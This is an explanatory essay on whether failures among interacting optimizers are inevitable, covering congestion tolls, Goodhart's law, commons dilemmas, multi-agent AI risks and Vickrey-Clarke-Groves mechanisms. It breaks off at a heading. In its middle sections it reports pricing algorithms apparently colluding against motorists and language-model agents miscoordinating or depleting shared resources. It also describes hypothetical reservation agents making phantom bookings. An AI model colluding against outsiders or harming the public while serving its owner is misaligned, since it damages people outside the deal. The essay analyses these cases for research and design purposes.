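# Are failures among interacting optimizers inevitable or a design choice?

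## Optimizers, shared metrics and three meanings of "inevitable"

An optimizer is any person, firm or program that chooses actions to raise a score or reach a goal. Examples include a commuter looking for the quickest way to work, a petrol station setting its price and a program bidding for advertising space. Optimizers seldom act alone. Commuters share roads, fishing fleets share fish stocks and pricing programs share customers, so what one does changes what the others can get. The combined result is often worse for all of them, or for the public, than another result they could have reached.

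People have long disagreed about whether this has to happen. Some writers hold that competition itself leads to losses as long as each party pursues its own objective. Others, many of them economists and computer scientists, blame the rules under which the parties interact. They work in mechanism design, the theory of writing rules under which self-interested behaviour gives good outcomes. The dispute now extends to AI systems, which already compete with one another in trading assets and setting prices. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of words, especially "failure" and "inevitable", which a small example helps to clarify.

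### Pigou's two roads

The English economist Arthur Pigou included a model of two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), he used it mainly to argue that industries with decreasing returns needed a tax on their output. That argument was wrong, but the model became the starting point for the analysis of congestion.

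In the current version, a fixed number of drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested. It takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so 15 minutes if a quarter of them do and an hour if they all do. Each driver wants the quickest trip, and no single driver affects the traffic.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less whenever anybody stays on the wide one. Choosing it is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other drivers do. So all the drivers choose it, and each spends an hour driving. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A driver who moved to the wide road would still need an hour. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give a short proof that no other equilibrium exists. If anyone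 were on the wide road, the narrow one would take less than an hour, and that person would gain by switching.

Now suppose that a dispatcher could tell each driver where to go. With a share x on the narrow road, the average trip in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The slope of this curve is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2, where the average is 3/4 of an hour, or 45 minutes. Half of the drivers still need an hour and the other half need only 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off than before. Selfish choice adds 15 minutes to the average trip, a third of the best average. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives this increase of a third as the worst case for any network whose delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

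The average trip time is a shared metric, a measure that several optimizers affect and that others rely on. A city might judge its road network by it, but each driver considers only their own trip time and ignores the delay their car causes everyone else on the narrow road. A toll can make drivers account for that delay. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the Pigouvian toll as the traffic on a road at the best split, multiplied by the rate at which delay grows with traffic. On the narrow road, the best traffic is 1/2 and the rate is 1, so the toll should be worth half an hour.

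A driver on the narrow road now spends x hours travelling and pays a toll equivalent to half an hour, while the wide road still takes one hour. Drivers switch to the wide road until x + 1/2 = 1, when half of them are on each road. The toll cuts the average trip to 45 minutes, even though the drivers are just as selfish as before.

A toll is a simple mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns participants' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. Other mechanisms ask people to report something, such as what a painting is worth to them. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth. Some designers have much more freedom than others. *Selfish Routing*, a university lecture by Markakis, contrasts cases in which a designer writes the whole game, and can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, with the many cases in which nobody can design the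 game from scratch. A city that adds a toll to existing roads is somewhere between the two.

The designer may also need to know how much traffic to expect. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, imagine a planner who expects only a quarter of the traffic that turns up and so sets a toll worth 15 minutes. Three quarters of the drivers then take the narrow road, and the average trip takes 1/4 + 9/16 of an hour, just under 49 minutes. That is shorter than the hour it takes without a toll, but longer than under the best split. On Pigou's roads, though, the half-hour toll is right at every level of traffic. The paper shows that such a toll is guaranteed to exist only when delays follow one particular family of formulas.

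The toll reduces the drivers' average travel time but not their total cost. Those on the narrow road now spend 30 minutes and pay the equivalent of another 30, while those on the wide road spend an hour, so every driver bears the same total cost as before the toll. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, proved that where delays are linear, Pigouvian tolls never lower the drivers' combined cost in time and money unless the money is returned to them. If the city shares out its takings equally, each driver gets back the equivalent of 15 minutes and everybody's total cost falls to 45. Welfare is the total value that an outcome gives to all those counted, so on these two roads the toll raises welfare if the city's takings are counted and leaves it unchanged if they are not.

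The jam is almost a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated. It isn't quite one because the drivers the dispatcher sends to the wide road gain nothing. If the drivers took turns on the narrow road from day to day, everyone would average 45 minutes, but each would still be tempted to take it every day.

A network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess in 1968 is a cleaner example. In the version that Cole and colleagues use, two routes each combine one wide and one narrow road. Traffic divides evenly between them, and each trip takes 90 minutes. Adding an instant link between the midpoints lets drivers combine the two narrow roads. They all do so, and each trip then takes two hours. If the link has a toll that drivers value at half an hour of travel time, they all return to the old routes and to 90 minutes.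 Nobody uses the link, so nobody pays the toll, and the drivers gain without any refund.

### When the metric is the target

In both road networks, the metric is sound and the problem is that nobody aims at it. The opposite problem arises when people aim at a metric that is only a stand-in for something else. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, originally claimed that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

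The best-known example of a shared metric failing may be a legend. In the story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, so the number of live cobras rose along with the count of dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four kinds, according to how the measure diverges from the goal. The story matters to the wider dispute because it illustrates how a rule-maker can cause the damage. The reward created a bad incentive where there had been none, whereas the toll corrected the incentives of Pigou's drivers.

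### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

"Failure", like "welfare", needs a careful definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The paired models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it. Because the researchers built the clash into the experiment, the failure rate doesn't show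 how often this would happen on a real road. But blocking the ambulance is clearly a failure for everyone, including the patient.

Conflict here covers every case in which agents have different but not wholly opposed goals and end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one of them could gain without any other losing. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all qualify. So does Pigou's traffic jam, although nobody in it is fighting, because half of the drivers could save 30 minutes without delaying the rest. Hammond and colleagues give the example of GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents managed a shared lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Those models are well behind current ones, so the figure is better evidence that the problem can arise than of how common it is today.

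When agents collude, they cooperate in a way that harms outsiders. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices to data such as competitors' behaviour and the weather. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one, which benefited the stations at motorists' expense. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude.

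Not every definition counts this as a failure. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the term for cases in which an agent's behaviour damages its own results because of what other agents do. By that definition, the petrol stations' behaviour was not a failure. The remedies also differ, because a rule-maker wants the parties to a conflict to cooperate more and the members of a cartel to cooperate less. A channel that lets two cars agree on which side to pull over would also let two sellers agree on a price.

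Greater skill does not help equally with all of these failures. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. The claim that failure is inevitable may therefore be true of one kind of failure and false of another.

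### Weak, default and strong readings

In the weak sense of "inevitable", no rules can remove all loss. Manheim and Garrabrant claim this about noisy measures. Choosing the highest scorers on an imperfect test also favors those whose scores were raised most by luck, and they write that this effect "cannot be avoided". This kind of claim does not specify the size of the loss, which may be trivial. Loss is not inevitable everywhere even in this sense, since the half-hour toll removes all of the wasted time on Pigou's roads. A planner with a bad traffic forecast, however, would be left with a loss of about four minutes.

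On the default reading of "inevitable", loss follows unless somebody supplies rules. The ecologist Garrett Hardin is the most famous exponent of this reading, though that was not clear at first. His 1968 essay on herders who overgraze a common pasture contains the sentence "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", which CEI's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* quotes as a summary of the conventional wisdom. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) said the essay's biggest mistake was omitting the adjective "unmanaged". He explained that a managed commons may work or fail, depending on the details, but that in an unmanaged one "ruin is inevitable". The 1968 essay had already proposed a remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and *The Tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* criticizes people who cite the essay for the catastrophe but overlook how much it says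 about regulation.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared a Nobel prize for her work on commons, is usually cited against Hardin. In *Crowding out Citizenship*, Ostrom (2000) rejects the presumption that people are "helplessly trapped" in social dilemmas until an outside authority rescues them. Much of this is compatible with the corrected version of Hardin's argument, since both allow that a commons can survive under rules. They still disagree about who can supply those rules and whether people are as uniformly selfish as Hardin's herders.

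On the strong reading, large loss follows under any rules that could be enforced. Enforceability matters because a toll does nothing if no authority controls the narrow road or if drivers can avoid the booth. Evidence that a commons collapsed without rules cannot establish the strong reading, since the default reading predicts the same collapse. A defender of the strong reading has to show that large loss remains under every rule that somebody could actually impose. A single enforceable rule that prevents large loss refutes the strong reading for the setting where it works.

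Suppose a traffic engineer calls Pigou's jam inevitable and an economist calls it a design fault. They may agree on every number, because the engineer is describing the roads without a toll and the economist is describing what a toll would do. The default reading of "inevitable" is then true and the strong one false, so the two claims are compatible. People can also disagree in substance while using the same words. Two people might both say that some delay is inevitable whatever the city does, but if one expects trips of 49 minutes after an imperfect toll and the other expects them to stay at an hour, only the second has a reason to oppose building the toll booth.

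A single work can shift between these readings. Manheim describes failures among interacting AI systems as "in some senses unavoidable", then suggests that many can be "mitigated, though not eliminated", which is the weak reading, and concludes that they are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated", which is close to the default reading. Manheim also warns that the problems will become intractable if designers put them off. This is close to the strong reading, but only if designers delay, because rules that would work before such systems are in wide use may be impossible to enforce afterwards.

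## The case that failure is inevitable

Three arguments make up most of the case that interacting optimizers are bound to fail. Manheim argues that no agent can fully model the others, so some of its actions will go wrong. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argues that competitors who sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win replace those who keep it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that exploiting a pattern in other people's behaviour gives them a reason to change it.

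### Incomplete models

An agent that tries to control something needs a model of it, and the model is nearly always simpler than the thing. Manheim points out that even the board game Go has more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, so no person or machine could represent them all. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Manheim infers that if a system is more complex than the model, any attempt to control it will be imperfect.

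Other agents add to the complexity because they are modelling too. Two-player Texas Hold'em poker has about 2.8 trillion possible combinations of cards. Betting raises the number of possible situations to around 10¹⁸, even in a version that limits the rounds of betting. A player also has to work out what an opponent's bet reveals about hidden cards, and whether the opponent meant it to mislead. Many learning systems avoid this difficulty by treating other agents as random noise or assuming that none is hostile.

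A rough model may work well in ordinary conditions, but an agent that searches hard for the highest score tends to push the system away from the conditions in which it learned the model. Manheim lists four ways a single agent can go wrong, based on his earlier classification of Goodhart's law with Garrabrant.

The mildest kind of failure is regressional, as when luck inflates high test scores. Suppose ability and luck vary equally among people sitting a test, and both follow a bell curve. People who score 20 points above the mean are then, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. The examiner will be disappointed in the high scorers, but choosing them is still better than choosing at random.

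Extremal failures happen when optimization pushes a system outside the range where it has been observed. Sometimes the model was always too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Manheim calls this model insufficiency. In a regime change, the system itself behaves differently past some point. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In a causal failure, the agent's own action breaks the pattern it relied on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who fills a windy area with windmills, which slow the wind the plan depended on.

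When several agents share a system, each can trigger these failures for the others. Two of the five modes Manheim distinguishes can occur without ill will. In accidental steering, agents' combined actions change a system in ways that at least one of them did not foresee, and push it past a point that none would have reached alone. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. Manheim gives the example of research groups that compete for a fixed pool of grants. They divert effort from research to applications, sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

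The other three modes involve a victim and an opponent. In adversarial optimization, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model, as when a trader buys heavily to make others expect a rise. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent corrupts the victim's evidence. A seller might do this by posting fake reviews, or an investor by hiding real trades in a private market. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system the victim runs on and can rewrite its objective or its data.

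### A threshold that nobody can see

Accidental steering gives the claim of inevitability its best support, because agents who want the same thing can cause it. In Manheim's model, each agent chooses a contribution and treats the size of that contribution as its measure of success. All the agents share one goal, whose value G depends on the sum S of their contributions and on a threshold T:

G = a + S if S is at most T, and G = a − S if S is greater than T.

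With five agents, a threshold of 10 and a = 0, if each agent contributes 2, the sum is 10 and the group gains 10. If each contributes 3, the sum is 15 and the group loses 15. One agent is enough to cause the collapse. If four contribute 2 and the fifth contributes 3, the sum is 11 and the group loses 11. The fifth agent sees only that its own contribution has gone up from 2 to 3, and has no sign that anything is wrong.

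A quota of 2 each would prevent this, but only if somebody knows the threshold. Manheim warns that people often discover such limits only after breaking them. A rough idea of the limit may be enough, though. A rule-maker who knows only that the threshold lies between 8 and 12 can set a quota of 1.6 and guarantee a gain of 8. Perfect knowledge would allow a gain of at most 12, so caution gives up at most a third of the best result. A quota of 2.4, based on a threshold of 12, would bring disaster if the threshold turned out to be 10.

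The agents in this model have no conflict of interest. If all five knew the threshold and could see the running total, nobody would want to push it past 10. After a collapse, anyone still contributing would gain by cutting back. So every equilibrium would have a total of exactly 10, the best result available. Publishing the total and the threshold could therefore replace the quota.

Manheim's real-world example, overfishing, is harder to fix. Fishing fleets in separate regions each see only their local fish, but the whole population collapses if their combined catch passes some level, and it recovers slowly. Each fleet keeps what it catches and shares the damage with everyone else, so information alone would not make it stop, and the quota would also need to be enforced.

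### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Manheim also cites a case in which two very simple programs produced a runaway price. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the two prices for days and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed the margin to buy one elsewhere if an order came in.

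Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of nearly 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 reaches $23.7 million in 51 days. On April 18, 2011, bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

Neither program could have caused the spiral alone. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would set its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither would change it again. When the two programs respond to each other, prices spiral upward if the product of their multipliers is above 1. Given profnath's discount, any bordeebook markup of more than about 0.17% would have been enough.

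A simple price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, but Eisen observes that neither had a "sanity check". The damage also seems to have been small, since used copies were available for about $36. Eisen thought there had to be other such spirals, but this case is better evidence that runaway interactions are easy to start than that they are hard to stop.

### Does imperfect control mean large loss?

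Conant and Ashby's theorem does not give the size of the loss. Where a system responds smoothly, a modest error in the model usually causes little loss. The planner on Pigou's roads who foresaw only a quarter of the traffic still kept the average trip within four minutes of the best possible. In the threshold model, however, one extra unit turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 11. To get from imperfect control to large loss, Manheim's argument requires the further premise that such thresholds are common and that optimizers tend to reach them before anyone has put safeguards in place.

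Poker, his own example of complexity, shows that a program can play well without a complete model of the game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built one that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Hold'em, although it fell far short of fully solving the game. Beating a human opponent is different, however, from reaching a good result for everyone at the table.

One of Manheim's claims would support a much stronger conclusion. He writes that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", and cites Allan Gibbard's 1973 paper *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. Gibbard's theorem shows that in any election with at least three possible outcomes, some voter will sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, unless one voter can dictate the result. This limits what a group can achieve by voting when its members may have any preferences, but it does not prevent simpler coordination,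 such as two drivers agreeing to keep right. Manheim himself later says, citing Ostrom, that groups can coordinate if they anticipate or notice a conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism.

He also discusses ways to limit the damage. An agent could choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the one with the highest score, which would keep it away from extremes but would not protect it from a hostile opponent. Engineers can give formal safety guarantees for self-driving cars because they understand the physics of collisions so well, but few other settings are understood that well.

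Manheim accepts that the failures so far have caused little disruption. He attributes this to the simplicity of the agents then in use and expects more sophisticated ones to trigger more failures. He also doubts that developers will adopt the remedies in time, because they will always be under pressure to put performance ahead of safety. Better models of the world would not remove that pressure, which comes from competition between developers.

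### Selection and the disappearance of uncounted values

Alexander's essay is about this kind of pressure. Its title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god, stands for everything cruel in modern civilization. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor to explain how a system can persist even though everyone in it hates it.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If n farms don't run filters, they earn 1,000 − n dollars a month each, and the others earn 700 − n.

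When every farm runs its filter, each earns $700. A farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, gaining $299 whatever the others do. The other farms together lose $999. If every farmer reasons this way, all thousand farms earn nothing. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each farmer does best by staying out while everyone else signs.

The lake is a social dilemma, and people could in principle reason their way to a better rule, but Alexander's wider argument does not depend on anyone's reasoning. Competitors for something, such as market share, get an opportunity to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest fall behind or die out. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, none has an advantage and all are worse off than before. The process repeats with each new opportunity until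 the competitors have nothing left to give up.

He illustrates this with rats on an island. While food is plentiful, they can spend their time making art. Once the population reaches the limit of the food supply, rats that give up art to find food leave more descendants, so art disappears even if no rat decides it is worthless.

A larger advantage speeds up the process. Suppose two kinds of firm start with equal shares of a market. Careful firms spend money on something customers never notice and grow by 5% a year, while careless firms save the money and grow by 6%. The careless firms have 72% of the market after 100 years and 99% after 500. If they grow by 10% a year instead, they reach 99% within 100 years. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, that no new careful firms appear and that nobody changes the rules.

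### What holds selection back

Alexander names four limits on this process. When resources are abundant, competitors can use some of them on things they care about without losing. Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, since even a ruthless slave-owner gets less work out of people who have no food or sleep. Winning may also depend on providing something that people want, as when firms win customers by making better products. Finally, people can coordinate by agreeing not to make the sacrifice, with or without a government to compel them.

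Of the limits on destructive competition, Scott Alexander trusts only coordination to last. As Zvi summarizes the reason in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, sufficiently advanced technology and optimization can wear away the others. For example, machines remove the physical limit set by workers' need for sleep, and firms that learn to persuade customers no longer have to please them. Batu El and James Zou have studied language models that compete for audiences, in work discussed in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

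The strength of the argument therefore depends on how close real competition comes to perfect competition. Zvi thinks people who despair treat the world as if competition were perfect, when kingdoms do not reliably expand to their breaking point and coffee does not keep filling up with poison. Alexander makes some allowance for this. He gives ten examples in which perfect competition would destroy all value and four others, including corporate welfare and the US Congress, in which weaker competition destroys only most of it.

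The assumption that people are completely selfish is also open to doubt. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that the gloomy result would change if people were only 95% selfish. On the lake, that much goodwill alone would not keep the filters running. A farmer who valued each dollar of the other farms' profit at five cents would count the harm from switching off as about $50, much less than the $299 gain. The farmer would have to value each of those dollars at 30 cents to keep the filter on.

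The farmers might achieve more with their goodwill by using it to support a rule. If running without a filter carried a fine of $300 a month, even a wholly selfish farmer would do slightly better by keeping the filter on. Alexander would presumably agree, since the lake example is the core of his objection to libertarianism.

Selection can also favour cooperation, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that it does so only under certain conditions: the same parties must meet repeatedly and recognize one another, they must be able to build reputations and punish cheats, and the process must work before too much damage accumulates. In their view, AI systems often fail to meet these conditions because they can act anonymously or through intermediaries and their owners can retrain them. This is their reply to the view that uncooperative AI systems will lose out because users will abandon them and regulators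 will reject them. The argument is a reason for pessimism about unregulated competition, but a rule-maker could try to supply the missing conditions, for example by keeping a register of which company is responsible for which system.

Rules can keep people stuck in a bad situation as well as help them escape one. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. The rules are perfectly enforced, but the country has no safe way to change them.

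### Optimization that undermines itself

Developers usually train an AI system on fixed data, tune it against a fixed measure of reward and test it on fixed benchmarks. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic because it treats the world as something that does not respond.

Its opening scenario is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation programs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, while pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people go without dinner, although every program has done what its owner wanted.

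The formal argument concerns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. A learning problem has *endogenous non-stationarity* if deploying the policy leads others to adapt, and their adaptation changes how the world behaves or what the policy earns. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the policy's expected return on historical data minus its expected return after others have adapted to it. A policy is *self-undermining* if the adjustment that would most improve its return on historical data lowers its return in deployment. In symbols, where θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings and J for expected return,

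∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0.

Trivedi and colleagues give conditions under which this must happen: the others respond in their own best interest, their responses vary smoothly with the policy, the adjustment would increase the return in deployment if the others did not react, and their responses harm the system's owner. The total change in the return is then the direct gain plus the effect of the responses. Suppose an adjustment would add 3 to the return if nobody reacted, and each unit of reaction subtracts 2. If the adjustment provokes r units of reaction, the return changes by 3 − 2r, so the owner is worse off when r exceeds 1.5.

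The result follows, but it depends mostly on the assumption that responses are both harmful and strong. Some adaptations help the system that provoked them. The paper's own examples include car insurers that monitor how customers drive and set premiums accordingly. If customers respond by braking more gently, the insurer's historical data become outdated, but the insurer also pays for fewer crashes.

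A loss to the optimizer may also be a gain for others. Suppose a trading program detects that a share can be bought for $100 on one exchange and sold for $101 on another. By buying on the first and selling on the second, it pushes the prices together until it has eliminated its own source of profit. Ordinary investors now get nearly the same price on both exchanges. So when a pattern disappears, that is not in itself a failure for the public.

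The paper measures public harm separately, as *equilibrium selection risk*. Many situations have several equilibria, some much better than others, and a powerful new system can move people from one to another. The risk is the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one, so it is positive when things get worse. Habits, infrastructure and network effects can then make it difficult or impossible to go back. A shift to a worse equilibrium leads to lasting damage more directly than the disappearance of a profitable pattern does, but the definition does not establish how often new systems move people to worse equilibria rather than better ones.

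### Whether greater capability makes it worse

Trivedi and colleagues claim that the self-undermining effect grows with capability. A weak system exploits a pattern only slightly, so others have little reason to adapt and the gap may remain small. A more capable system exploits it more deeply, so others have more reason to respond and do so more abruptly. This is plausible for the reservation programs, since a restaurant has little reason to overbook if only a few bookings are false, but much more if half its tables stand empty.

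The formal result does not include capability among its conditions, so it does not prove the claim. A more capable system might also foresee the reaction and hold back. A reservation program that expected restaurants to overbook could make fewer phantom bookings, and a fishing fleet with a good model of the fish population might catch less this year to catch more next year.

The paper offers several replies to this objection. Past data cannot show how people will respond to a system unlike any that existed before. People who know that a system is predicting them may change their behaviour in response. The number of possible combinations of responses also grows too fast for anyone to calculate them all. Like Manheim's points, these rule out perfect prediction but don't establish that the remaining errors are large.

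Even a system that could predict everyone's reactions would lack the right to make decisions for them. People in open societies disagree about values and expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. If they regard an arrangement as illegitimate, they may resist it or withdraw, and then it stops working. This is an argument against control by a single optimizer, but it leaves open what people and AI systems could achieve under rules they accept.

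Trivedi and colleagues conclude that developers should test systems against opponents that adapt, preserve people's ability to make their own decisions, and treat institutions as "design primitives", meaning basic parts of a system that its designers include from the start. Their examples of such institutions include bidding rules and reputation systems for markets in which AI agents trade. They cite Ostrom and the founders of mechanism design for the idea that institutions can make cooperation worthwhile for each participant. They also reject waiting for proof of serious harm, because by then the technology may be too entrenched to change easily.

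### Which kind of inevitability

Manheim's argument establishes the weak reading of "inevitable", that some error will remain under any rules, for any system too complex for its agents to model fully. The threshold model also supports the default reading, since the group can collapse if nobody limits the total. To support the strong reading, Manheim would have to show that large losses remain even when a rule-maker can set a cautious limit on what agents do. That could happen if nobody knew even roughly where the threshold lay, or if the agents were already too widespread to control.

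Alexander's argument supports the default reading, because he lists coordination among the things that can stop the process. It comes closest to the strong reading when the rule-makers also compete with each other. A country that makes its fish farms run filters may lose business to one that doesn't, and an agreement between the two countries may fail in the same way as the farmers' pact. Large loss would then be inevitable only if no enforceable agreement covered enough of the competitors.

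Trivedi and colleagues also support the default reading, but their claim covers only systems that developers build as if nobody will react to them. They call cooperation from such systems "unlikely" rather than impossible. Their advice to build institutions in from the start would be pointless if every enforceable rule still led to large loss.

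## The case that failure is a design choice

To argue that failure is a design choice, one has to produce rules that prevent it and show that selfish participants would follow them. Mechanism designers do this in two ways. If they can write the whole game, as an auctioneer can, they look for rules under which participants do best by being honest. If the game already exists, they add something to it, such as a contract, while leaving all the players' old moves available.

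### The second-price auction

Suppose several people want a painting, and the seller wants it to go to the person who values it most. Only the bidders know how much it is worth to them. If the seller gives it away to whoever reports the highest value, everyone will exaggerate. If the winner pays the winning bid, everyone will bid less than the painting is worth to them, because a bidder who pays full value gains nothing by winning.

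How far below their value people bid depends on their guesses about the other bidders. The economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), worked out a simple case in which each of N bidders is equally likely to have any value from zero up to some limit. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. The bidder with the highest value still wins.

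This fails when the bidders differ. Suppose everyone knows that Ann values the painting at $80, while Ben's value could be anything from zero to $100. If Ann's bid were fixed, Ben would narrowly beat it whenever his value was higher, so in equilibrium she bids at random between $40 and $64. If Ben's value is $70, he bids about $57, so he sometimes wins a painting that is worth $10 more to Ann.

Vickrey's solution was to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is then a dominant strategy. To see why, take a bidder who values the painting at $100, and let p be the highest bid from anyone else.

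- If p is $70, a truthful bid wins and gains $30. Any other bid above $70 has the same result, because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. A bid below $70 loses the painting and the $30.
- If p is $120, a truthful bid loses and costs nothing. Only a bid above $120 would change that, and the bidder would then pay $120 for something worth $100.
- If p is exactly $100, winning and losing are equally good.

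The same reasoning works for any value and any p, so no other bid can do better than a truthful one. The bidder does not need to know p or guess how anyone else will behave. When everyone bids truthfully, the painting goes to the person who values it most.

The seller need not lose money by charging the second-highest bid. In Vickrey's simple case, the two kinds of auction bring in the same amount on average, about $33 if there are two bidders with values between zero and $100. Charging the third-highest bid would not improve matters further, because bidders would then offer more than the painting was worth to them in the hope that the third bid would be low.

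### Charging people for the harm they cause

A second-price auction charges the winner the runner-up's bid. That bid measures the harm that winning does to others, because the runner-up would have got the item if the winner had stayed away. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to group decisions in the early 1970s. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the rule-maker asks everyone to report their values, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others.

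Suppose three agents must choose between options A and B. Agent 1 values A at 10 and B at 0. Agent 2 values B at 6, Agent 3 values B at 7, and both value A at 0. B has the higher total value, 13 against 10, so the rule-maker chooses B.

| Agent | True value | Best total for the others without this agent | Others' total under B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | B: 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
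| 3 | B: 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Without agent 2, A would have beaten B by 10 to 7. Agent 2's presence therefore leaves the others 3 worse off, so it pays 3. It still gains 3 after the payment, as does agent 3.

Agent 1 could get A only by reporting a value above 13. It would then have to pay 13, the value the others lose, for something worth 10 to it. Agent 2 cannot save money by understating its value. If it reports 4 instead of 6, B still wins and agent 2 still pays 3. If it reports 2, A wins and agent 2 loses its gain.

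In a textbook chapter, the computer scientist Noam Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves that this works in general. An agent's gain is its own value for the chosen outcome minus its payment:

gain = own value + others' reported total − best total for the others without this agent.

The agent's report does not affect the last term, so the agent wants the outcome that maximizes the sum of the first two. That sum is the total value of the outcome, counting the agent's own value truthfully. The rule-maker chooses the outcome with the highest total of reported values, so the agent gets what it wants by telling the truth.

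The result overturned a common belief that no method could efficiently provide public goods, such as bridges and clean air, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid. Paul Samuelson had conjectured this in 1954, reasoning that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Most economists agreed with him until 1970, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's Nobel prize in economics.

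Suppose a bridge costs $90,000 and three villages value it at $40,000, $35,000 and $30,000. Together they value it at $105,000, so it is worth building. Under the Clarke-Groves rule, each village pays the cost minus what the other two say the bridge is worth to them. The village that values it most pays $90,000 − $65,000 = $25,000. Understating its value would not reduce this payment, but if it reported less than $25,000, the bridge would not be built and the village would lose a net gain of $15,000.

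The other villages pay $20,000 and $15,000, which brings the total to $60,000, so someone else must cover the remaining $30,000. Vickrey had met the same problem in 1961, when he devised a public agency that would buy and sell a commodity on terms that rewarded honesty. The agency would pay suppliers more than it collected from buyers, and he doubted that the benefits could justify the cost.

In other cases the mechanism collects a surplus that the rule-maker has trouble giving back. The city in Pigou's example could return the toll money because no single driver affected the total. But if the rule-maker returned the payments in equal shares to the three agents choosing between A and B, agent 1 could gain by reporting 12 instead of 10. B would still win, and agents 2 and 3 would pay 5 and 6 instead of 3 and 4. This would raise agent 1's share, so honesty would no longer be its best strategy.

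### The revelation principle

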